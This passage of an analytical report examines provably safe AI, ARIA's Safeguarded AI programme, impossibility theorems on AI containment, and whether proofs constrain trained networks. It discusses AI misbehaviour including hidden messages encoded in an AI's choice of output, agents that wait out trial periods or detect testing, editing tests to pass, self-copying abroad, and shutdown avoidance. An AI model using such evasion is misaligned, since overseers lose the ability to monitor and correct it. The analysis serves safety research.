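Dalrymple wants such bounds to hold for every starting condition the world model allows. Some AI systems would draft parts of the world model and the specification, and people would review each change as programmers review code. Other AI systems would search for proofs. Training would also reward the controller for being easy to verify.

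### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weakest options | Intermediate options | Strongest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a simulator that a machine learned and nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, written partly by AI; at level 3, experts audit them fully | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
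| Safety specification (0–7) | None, people's intuitions, or plain English that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logic that relies on learned concepts | A hand-written definition of safety in general, or a complete statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or various kinds of testing | Methods that would cover every case if they ran forever | A proven limit on the probability of failure, at best with a proof short enough for people to read |

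They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, where the method at least shows how much it has left unchecked after a limited time. A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect doesn't establish what will happen in the real world.

One system can mix levels. The water company might have a rigorous model of its pumps and a much looser one of its customers. The gatekeeper can refuse anything that arrives without a proof, so it doesn't need to judge every possible program, which no algorithm can do. However, it will then refuse some safe actions.

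Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that modelling the world may be more feasible than understanding a trained network. They compare this to chess, whose rules are far simpler than a program that plays it well. A model of the world may likewise be simpler than a network that acts skilfully in it, though they leave open whether this holds in any given domain. It seems plausible for a water system, whose engineers already have good equations. It is harder to believe for a conversation, where the "rules" include how people react to what they read.

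### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went much further in *Provably safe systems*, calling provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence and claiming that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AI to help make and release a virus. The design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it is harmless, chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

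If all hardware worked this way, it would deal with misuse and careless competitors, which a proof about one company's model does not. But the world would have to replace or lock down its powerful chips, its laboratories and much else. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the most powerful deployed systems would generally be ordinary code that comes with a proof, rather than neural networks.

They use Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that there is no other path. The theorem says that whatever is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states. So, they argue, if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a powerful AI may find it.

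This is true of a computer that the axioms describe completely, since one could in principle check every state, but not of a computer connected to a world that the axioms describe only in part. Without the assumption that the flow never drops below 1,000 litres, the water model could no longer be used to prove that 2,000 milligrams is safe, but the flow in the real pipes would be the same. A proof may also exist without anyone being able to find it. So the lack of a proof leaves people without a guarantee, but doesn't show that the system will fail.

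Both also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is more cautious. It presents the approach as one of several that researchers should pursue together and accepts a limit on the probability of harm where nobody can rule harm out.

### What happens when the model leaves something out

Suppose a certificate limits the chance of harm to 1 in 10,000, and the proof is flawless. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that the world model omits some pathway to harm, and that if it does, harm follows half the time. The total chance of harm is then up to

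0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 percent. The omission alone adds 1 percent, a hundred times the certified bound. In the water example, the missing pathway might be a factory tank whose contents can flow back into the main when the pressure drops.

A better proof hardly helps, but a more complete model helps a great deal:

| Certified bound | Chance that the model omits a pathway | Total chance of harm |
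|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 1.00% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that uncertainty about the model belongs in the model. If the engineers enter the 2 percent and the one half, the verifier can't certify 1 in 10,000 and the gatekeeper blocks the system, as it should. But someone has to estimate the 2 percent chance that the engineers have overlooked something. Two people who give different estimates can accept the same proof and still disagree about whether the system is safe.

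Some errors build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent, this lower bound is 99 percent for 10 steps but 37 percent for 1,000. They therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited period and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe mode, if it doesn't pass again at the end. Recertification doesn't solve the problem of the factory tank, which will be missing from the model each time until someone notices it.

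A capable AI may also be unusually good at finding gaps in the world model. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible plans uses a causal pathway missing from the model. A plan chosen at random will almost certainly avoid it, but an AI that compares a million plans will find about 100 that use it. If those plans look best because the model leaves out their drawbacks, the AI will choose one of them, even if it intends no harm. An estimate of model error based on ordinary operation could therefore be much too low once a powerful optimiser is choosing the plans.

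### Biology and people

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody will have adequate world models for the most worrying threats any time soon. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce a 50 percent chance of failure only to about 40 percent. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal verification, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

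Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying that the risk of harmful use is below some limit for each DNA sequence a customer orders. Dickson replied that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

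Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a safety guarantee doesn't need a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check that no pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Each check would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. Because the model is conservative, the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the full system is too hard for current technology.

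This is a good answer to Dickson's point about simulating whole bodies, but a weaker one to the problem of omissions. Dickson notes that someone could also do harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human DNA, which a test for viral entry wouldn't cover. Biologists would have to think of every such route. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That looks much more feasible, but it wouldn't protect against a pathogen nobody had thought to list.

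People's responses to an AI's messages are harder to model than water use. A model can allow for any water use within a range because the range is narrow and the AI has little influence over it, but an AI's messages affect what people do. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows every response a person might have to a message, some of those responses will be disastrous, and the verifier can't certify any message. To narrow the range of responses, researchers would need a reliable theory of what can and can't persuade people.

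Ammann accepts part of this and doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, but proposes limiting how much the AI can communicate on narrower tasks. Suppose 1,024 factory schedules all meet the specification. By choosing among them, the AI can send a hidden 10-bit message, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it must also prove that its schedule is the only one that meets the specification, it can only give that schedule or refuse, which conveys a single bit. This is a clever way to contain a system that might be hostile, but it works only for tasks with one right answer, or nearly one.

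Dalrymple and colleagues also have a more general reply to people who doubt that good enough world models are possible. The AI systems that people fear most are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. So if AI is that dangerous, adequate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only the parts of the world that matter to one plan, while the safety model has to cover every plan. The AI's understanding might also be spread across its weights, where nobody can audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible for people to interpret.

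### Writing down what counts as harm

Even with a flawless model of the world, someone would still have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful avoids the need to know those facts, but then someone has to find out what a trained network believes.

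Even a careful definition of harm can miss some harms. Dalrymple's example of a specification counts harm only if it wouldn't have happened had the AI done nothing. For a water system, doing nothing means adding no chlorine. If an AI added far too little chlorine, people would become ill, but the same people would have become ill with none, so by this definition the AI has harmed nobody. Comparing the AI with the previous human operators would fix this case, but the engineers would then have to model the operators too.

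Something that usually goes along with safety, such as a normal reading on a chlorine sensor, is often easier to specify than safety itself. But an AI that tries hard to satisfy the specification could keep the reading normal by running clean water past the sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. Learning the specification from human choices is also a problem, because even unlimited data usually fit many different accounts of what people want.

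There is some evidence about how often automatic translation into formal specifications goes wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary English into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 25 to 34 percent of cases. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot runs. In about a quarter of them, the success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but a proof checker can't catch the ones that remain.

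Defenders of the approach have several replies. Engineers can often specify safety for a whole system when they can't for its parts. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to state. A specification can also be deliberately strict, forbidding whole regions of possible outcomes without describing everything people value. AI can help by producing surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. Because the specification is explicit, regulators and the public can read and debate it.

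These replies work best for narrow tasks. A specification used to decide whether to resume frontier development would have to exclude the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI. Those include political manipulation and a gradual loss of human control, which are much harder to describe as forbidden regions than a chlorine level is.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Since models will sometimes be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup system that takes over when they differ. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to prove, before each action, that the backup could still rescue the situation afterwards, rather than prove that the AI's whole plan is safe.

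Suppose the chlorine concentration can rise by at most 0.4 milligrams per litre each minute, and the backup takes two minutes to stop a rise. The AI may act for another minute only if the concentration is at most 2.8; otherwise the backup takes over. Each proof covers only three minutes, one for the AI and two for the backup, and the worst case in that time is 2.8 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 4, which is just within the limit.

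Contrary to a comment on Ammann's post, a monitor is still useful when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right and the monitor helps to check whether it is. A more serious difficulty is that this approach works only when the backup can undo the damage in time, as it can by diluting the water. It can't recall a virus that someone has released or an AI system that has copied itself to computers abroad.

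Monitors can also miss things. In a test that Li and colleagues report, the best of 13 AI judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling whether a robot had succeeded at a task, where guessing would give 0.5. Dantas and colleagues reviewed a household study in which monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65 percent, but they found that the guarantees of such monitors cover only single steps or short periods.

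Blocking unsafe actions may also prevent an agent from doing much useful work. In one study of AI agents handling customer transactions, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and warn that the evidence for it comes from a single study. A gatekeeper that required proofs would also block the other unsafe routes, as long as the model and the specification covered them, but it wouldn't help the agent find a safe one.

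### Does the proof describe this machine?

Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a valid proof that it can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine they received matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Users of an AI system on the internet can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require intensive and continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which could themselves create security risks.

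To address this, Ammann proposes combining certificates with cryptography. A chip could confirm that it is running exactly the program that passed the check. The same methods might help with the secrecy problem that Carlsmith raised about international oversight of AI. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince an inspector that a statement about its system is true without revealing anything else about the system. According to Dalrymple's thesis, such proofs take a lot of computation, though the amount needed is falling.

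Cryptography reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to trust the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, which would make a finished chip harder to alter. Inspectors would still have to check that the factory built the chip as designed. That is probably easier than inspecting every data centre continuously, but it is the kind of physical checking Dickson had in mind.

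### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a British programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director.

The 2024 thesis had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A separate organisation would receive £18 million to train AI to use that language. Other teams would apply the results to a valuable task, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. Dalrymple wanted to show by the end of the programme that a certified system could beat existing operations in both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain.

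Dalrymple's more ambitious aim was for the leading countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Those systems would eventually help defend humanity against rogue AI, and once the defences were good enough, it would be safe to lift the restrictions. Dalrymple thought the parties might accept such a deal if it lasted less than 15 years and certified systems delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

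In this plan, the proofs would make a long period of restraint easier to bear, and its end would depend on the state of the world's defences. Even so, at exactly those limits, 15 years of certified AI would be worth only as much as nine months of unconstrained AI (15 × 0.05 = 0.75 years), so parties would agree to the restraint only if they were quite afraid of the alternative.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. A special team to train AI for the programme no longer seemed worth the money, because ordinary models would probably soon acquire many of the same skills. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen, and ARIA cancelled that part of the programme. The new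 plan was to build a broader set of tools for any AI to use. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann published a new *Safeguarded AI* thesis in May 2026 that moved the £18 million to the tools and dropped a central part of the original plan. Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned instead to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

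The original scheme may still work. AI progress made one part of it unnecessary and politics made another part less likely, but neither change affects the mathematics. AI progress also left less time to build models of the world that people can trust, which is slow work. Securing software requires much less of this modelling, since a program is already a precise object. Ammann still lists as an open question whether leading AI systems will stay steerable through 2030, because the programme relies on them to help write the models and specifications that people then check.

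### What a success would license

If the programme succeeded completely, a grid operator could have a certified AI controller that outperformed its engineers. Regulators would then have a good reason to allow it on that grid, as long as monitoring kept showing that the model matched the grid. They could approve other controllers after similar work. Much of that work goes into the model and the specification, which engineers could reuse when a new AI system took over the same job.

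That doesn't amount to resuming general scaling. The grid controller might run on a model that existed before the pause, in which case nobody would have to train anything more capable. Dalrymple also recommended choosing domains that science already understands well and that aren't too sensitive to small disturbances. That is sensible for a demonstration, but we would learn little from its success about a general agent that writes software, negotiates with people and does research. Ammann's commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used such AI only for tasks they could formally verify. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the approach couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

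A company could go further and propose to train a much more capable model but use it only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple's 2024 design allows for this. The AI that helps write world models and specifications would stay at roughly human level, while the system behind the gatekeeper might be far more capable. But Ammann doesn't claim that the approach would contain an AI that could discover and exploit new laws of physics by thought and simulation alone.

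This would be a real resumption, but the certificates would cover only the danger from outputs that pass through the gatekeeper. The company would also need to contain the model during training, which is when OpenAI's agent reached the internet in September. It would have to stop thieves from taking the model and running it without a gatekeeper, and it would have to keep using the gatekeeper even when a competitor pulled ahead.

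The verified firewall could help prevent the theft of model files. Protecting those files better was one of Anthropic's two main purposes in delaying its next model, and a proof that part of its network has no exploitable flaws would be useful evidence that it had done so. Someone mainly worried about theft might then agree to resume, but someone who mainly feared the model itself would have learned very little about it. An international agreement could permit certified grid controllers and verified firewalls from its first day and still forbid every training run above its limit.

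## Impossibility theorems and whether they could rule out resumption

A theorem might also settle the decision by showing that nobody should resume development. Several papers argue that verifying or containing advanced AI is impossible, and most of their proofs build on Alan Turing's 1936 result about whether computer programs stop.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. For example, a short program could check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell whether this program ever stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, the famous claim that no such number exists,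 is true.

Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input. His proof, like the earlier file-deletion example, uses a program that does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, are still easy. But whether a program ever gives dangerous instructions is a question about its behaviour, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

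### Turning a harm-checker into a halting-checker

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to show that no perfect harm-checker exists. Such a checker would take any program and input, always finish, and correctly report whether running the program would harm people. Suppose someone had one. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines:

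1. Run T on I.
2. Harm people.

The argument then goes as follows:

- Line 1 harms nobody, because T runs in isolation from the outside world.
- If T stops, HaltHarm moves on to line 2 and harms people.
- If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches line 2, and nobody comes to harm.
- HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
- Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker without running it. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.

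This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one way of harming people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, which would mean blocking its actions when they would do harm and allowing them otherwise.

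However, a system that can simulate any program can still be provably safe. The one-line proof about the speed limiter on the robot arm described earlier would hold even if the arm's planner could simulate any program. The definition of containment is also strict. A gatekeeper that blocks every action that lacks a safety proof will block some harmless ones, so it doesn't meet the definition even if it lets nothing harmful through.

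The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version says this only of "total" containment, and adds that in the best case people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. Those errors could all be false alarms, because a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless never approves a harmful one, provided its assumptions are true.

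Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in that way. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which programs are useful, not part of the theorem.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows how much people can decide case by case, even when no algorithm solves the general problem. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 programs of size five seemed to run forever, but that nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the size-five case with a machine-checked proof. The general problem remains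 undecidable, and larger sizes need new ideas.

### Agents that someone has modified

Nayebi uses the same kind of proof for corrigibility. Suppose an attacker overwrites the values of a well-designed agent, and an inspector wants to know whether the modified agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can answer this for every agent and environment. For any program P, one can build an agent that takes a forbidden action if P halts and otherwise does nothing, so an algorithm that always answered correctly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

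Nayebi also considers inspectors who get help from oversight schemes, such as debates between AI systems. The problem remains undecidable if the agents can consult the same scheme, because their behaviour can then depend on questions the scheme cannot answer.

This result is a problem for an inspector who seizes a stolen and altered model and hopes for a universal test. It is less of a problem for a developer checking its own model, because the developer can refuse to run any version that differs from the one it checked.

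### The result from Kolmogorov complexity

A different limit, claimed in an April 2026 paper, is based on how much information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce it.

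Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound system of proof, once n is large enough, no proof exists of any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose there were such a proof for n = 1,000,000. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of this form, then print the x in it. The program might be 10,000 bits long, plus a few dozen bits to specify n. It would then be a description of x about 10,000 bits long, contradicting the proof that x has no description of a million bits or fewer.

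Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity, but this doesn't follow. The theorem rules out proving that a case is both compliant and complex, but a verifier only has to prove that it is compliant. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 30 kilometres an hour, the input is a million bits of random camera noise, and the output is a speed of 25. The case is very complex, but proving compliance only requires showing that 25 is less than 30.

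Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case. If the conclusion were true, this remedy would also fail, because a fixed checker would have to accept those proofs.

The weaker claim that any sound proof system misses some harmless programs is correct when the policy concerns everything a program will ever do. Suppose every harmless program had a proof of harmlessness. Then someone could search for that proof while simulating the program to see whether it did harm. One of the two searches would always succeed, so together they would make a perfect harm-checker, which is impossible. A developer who needs only one good program can still avoid the programs that the proof system misses.

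### What other impossibility claims assume

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed several dozen claims and sorted them by the mechanism behind them: limits of deduction, limits of learning from finite experience, causes that look the same from outside, trade-offs between goals, and lack of computing power. They also recorded which claims had proofs and noted some of the assumptions. The assumptions matter most for a decision about resuming:

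| Claim | What it assumes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No method verifies all software and agents | The method must be right about every case | Verifying programs chosen for the purpose |
| People cannot fully control an AI | Control means literal obedience, even to self-contradictory orders | Control that allows for common sense |
| Behaviour doesn't reveal preferences | The observer knows nothing about how the agent plans | Inferring preferences with extra assumptions |
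| No learning method is better than any other overall | All possible problems are equally likely | Learning about a world with regular patterns |
| Nobody can prevent an AI's rewards from becoming corrupted | Nothing limits how the corruption works | Checking rewards against one another |
| Nobody can explain an AI's decisions both accurately and comprehensibly | An explanation is a complete proof | Partial explanations that people can use |

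The survey lists the claim about explanations as unproven and describes the proof about control as covering only degenerate conditions. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this proof would also show that people cannot control other people, or even themselves. They treat whether anyone can switch off an intelligent agent as an open question, with results in both directions under particular assumptions. The later theorems about agents' preferences and shutdown also apply only to agents that meet their conditions.

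Trade-off results show that some desirable conditions can't all be met at once, which doesn't necessarily rule out resumption. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so an AI that tries to serve everyone's preferences can't meet them all either. But governments have the same problem, and people don't usually conclude that there should be no governments.

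Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100 percent guarantees but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They then ask how much is enough, a question that no theorem in their survey answers.

### From "no universal checker" to "no safe system"

Much of the pessimism about these theorems comes from treating two claims as one:

- No algorithm correctly judges the safety of every program.
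- No sufficiently capable program is safe.

Turing's argument supports only the claim about algorithms. A designer can get around it by starting with a proof and writing a program to fit it. Similarly, finding the prime factors of a very large number may be hopeless, but anyone who chooses two primes and multiplies them knows the factors of the result.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue for a more cautious conclusion, that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have a provable limit. For example, we may be unable to predict a distant digit of π without calculating it, but we know that it lies between 0 and 9.

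According to an opinion article in Scientific American, alignment is a fool's errand because of the scale of the problem. Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it might face, but a proof can cover the untested ones.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest negative claim, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. A designer may prove that the current version of a general AI is safe, but the AI might then rewrite itself. The paper models this rewriting as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing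 can have a lasting safety certificate.

A small example shows why this conclusion is too strong. A program counts as safe here if it answers every question, and all answers are whole numbers from 0 upwards. The rewriting rule produces a successor that first checks the old program's answer to question 0. If that answer is 0, the successor never answers anything. If it is larger, the successor answers each question with the old program's answer plus 1.

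This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it makes the safe program that always answers 0 unsafe. But if we start with a program that always answers 1, its successor always answers 2, the next always answers 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that every version is safe. The theorem rules out a method that works for all starting programs, but a developer has to certify only one.

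These programs are not intelligent, but the theorem doesn't depend on intelligence. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem need not apply to a system restricted to a small set of permitted changes, though the restriction would make the system less able to improve itself. The proof doesn't address the important question of how much ability it would lose.

The paper also argues that using one general AI to supervise another only moves the problem, because the supervisor needs a supervisor too. This is a fair objection to schemes that rely on the supervisor's judgement. But people can inspect a proof checker themselves, so it doesn't need another AI to supervise it.

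### Systems built to be checkable

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can judge an arbitrary AI. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. They start with the property of always stopping. A standard neural network has this property because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps for each input. In principle, one could then run it on every possible input and have a judge program approve or reject each output.

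This makes the question decidable, but far from practical to answer. A model that accepts 1,000 tokens (pieces of text), each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit. Even if checking each input took only one step, that limit would cover only inputs of 80 bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text.

They therefore suggest a filter, in which the judge examines each output as the model produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output meets the judge's standard, whatever the network is like inside. As they acknowledge, the hard part is then writing the judge, which is much the same problem as writing a safety specification.

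Agents complicate this further because they run the network in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They state that stopping doesn't make a system aligned. An agent can do irreversible damage before its counter runs out, or start another program that keeps running after the agent stops.

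Melo and colleagues limit how long the agent runs, while Nayebi limits how many steps ahead the verifier checks. With a fixed number of steps, the verifier no longer has to determine whether something will ever happen. Nayebi claims that a fast randomised test can then decide whether an agent has exactly zero chance of violating corrigibility within those steps, and that an outsider can verify the result using a zero-knowledge proof.

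The claim that a fast test can tell whether an agent's chance of misbehaving is exactly zero looks too strong. Suppose an agent guesses a random 100-bit password and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving is about 1 in 10³⁰, which no feasible number of trial runs would distinguish from zero. Checking every possible sequence of random choices would reveal the difference, but could take far too long.

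Trial runs can still support an upper limit on the probability of misbehavior. If an agent behaves well in 10,000 independent runs, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance of misbehaving in a similar run is below about 0.03 percent. This might be good enough for a short, low-stakes task. But the limit doesn't cover an agent that waits to misbehave until just after the trial period ends, and real-world conditions may differ from those in the trials.

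### Networks that come from a search

The argument that designers can choose a provable program assumes that they design the program, which AI companies mostly don't do. Training searches for weights that perform well, and it doesn't favour weights with a simple safety proof unless someone deliberately makes it do so. Nayebi thinks that people are unlikely to restrict themselves to a class of agents that a verifier can handle. If so, the existence of provably safe programs may offer little reassurance about the programs that companies actually train.

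One of Gumbau Mezquita's results strengthens this reply, since companies rely heavily on testing. For any finite set of tests fixed in advance, there is a system that behaves well on all of them and badly on everything else. The same holds if developers add more tests, so a perfect record never rules out serious failures outside the tests.

Developers can get stronger evidence from tests by choosing them at random and keeping them secret. A system that misbehaves on a tenth of inputs would have only about a 0.003 percent chance of passing 100 such tests. But random tests may still miss the rare inputs that matter most, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested.

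This is a good reason to distrust a company that offers only test results, and perhaps to stay paused. But it depends on how companies currently build AI, and the theorems don't show that they have to build it this way. Companies could train networks to be easier to verify, or put an unverified network behind a gatekeeper. For a network that runs for a fixed number of steps, the main obstacle is how hard it is to analyse in practice, not undecidability.

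### What a decisive negative theorem would need

To settle the decision against resuming, a theorem would have to cover every system that anyone might build after the pause, including those with gatekeepers, step limits, restricted self-modification or designs nobody has thought of yet. It would also have to rule out tolerable guarantees as well as perfect ones. In rough form, it would have to prove that

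P(catastrophe) > r for every system worth building and every way of building and guarding it

where r is the highest risk that any reasonable person would accept.

A proof that the risk of catastrophe always exceeds 10 percent would settle the question for many people, but not for someone willing to accept a risk of up to about 97 percent, the limit in Bostrom's simplest calculation. To persuade that person, the theorem would have to show that catastrophe was almost certain.

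No known result comes close to ruling out resumption. The theorems of Alfonseca and colleagues and of Nayebi concern a checker that must be right about every program, and neither sets a minimum risk for a system that a developer has chosen carefully. Hasan's theorem concerns proofs of complexity, and Gumbau Mezquita's does not rule out proofs for individual systems. Gumbau Mezquita also writes that whether a particular system will fail is an empirical question.

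Proving an impossibility theorem strong enough to rule out resumption would be at least as hard as proving a powerful AI safe. Mathematicians would need formal definitions of catastrophe and of a system worth building. They would also need a model of the world accurate enough to show that every safeguard fails, since a single safe design would refute the claim.

The existing theorems could still settle the question for someone who would resume development only with a method that judges every AI without error, since no such method can exist. They also matter for the terms of a pause. If a treaty kept its limits in place until researchers could verify the safety of an arbitrary AI system, the limits would be permanent, even if the governments that signed it hadn't intended that. Requiring developers to prove that each particular system is safe would instead set a condition they might be able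 to meet.

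## Whether proofs about formal models constrain trained networks

Before a developer can use a theorem to show that its system is safe, someone has to connect the theorem to the network that training produced. The connecting argument has three premises:

1. Every system in some class M has a safety property.
2. The trained network belongs to M, or comes close to it.
3. A system that comes close to M keeps the property, or nearly all of it.

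Whether the network is close to M, and whether close is good enough, depends on what training did to its weights.

### What training selects for

Every network maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the network does and 0 to everything else, so we cannot use this fact to predict what a network will do next. The theorems meant to guarantee safety apply only to much narrower classes of agent. Nayebi's agent must have five particular scores with suitable weights, and Thornley's must have no preference between earlier and later shutdown.

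Training doesn't write such scores or gaps into a network. It rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on 100,000 tasks and rewards it whenever its code passes the tests. An agent that wants working code and an agent that wants passing tests might do the same thing on all 100,000 and earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour either goal. The difference appears only later, when the agent gets a task in which it could edit the tests.

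*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. It assumes that an agent has learned some goal that fits its training and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it met in training. Its training therefore doesn't determine how much the agent values the states it can reach.

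For any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap the value of the shutdown state with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training just as well, but it makes the agent avoid shutdown, because the agent can now receive the larger value repeatedly and receives the shutdown value only once. If we shuffle eleven different positive values among ten such states and the shutdown state, shutdown can be the best choice only when it gets the highest value, which happens one time in eleven.

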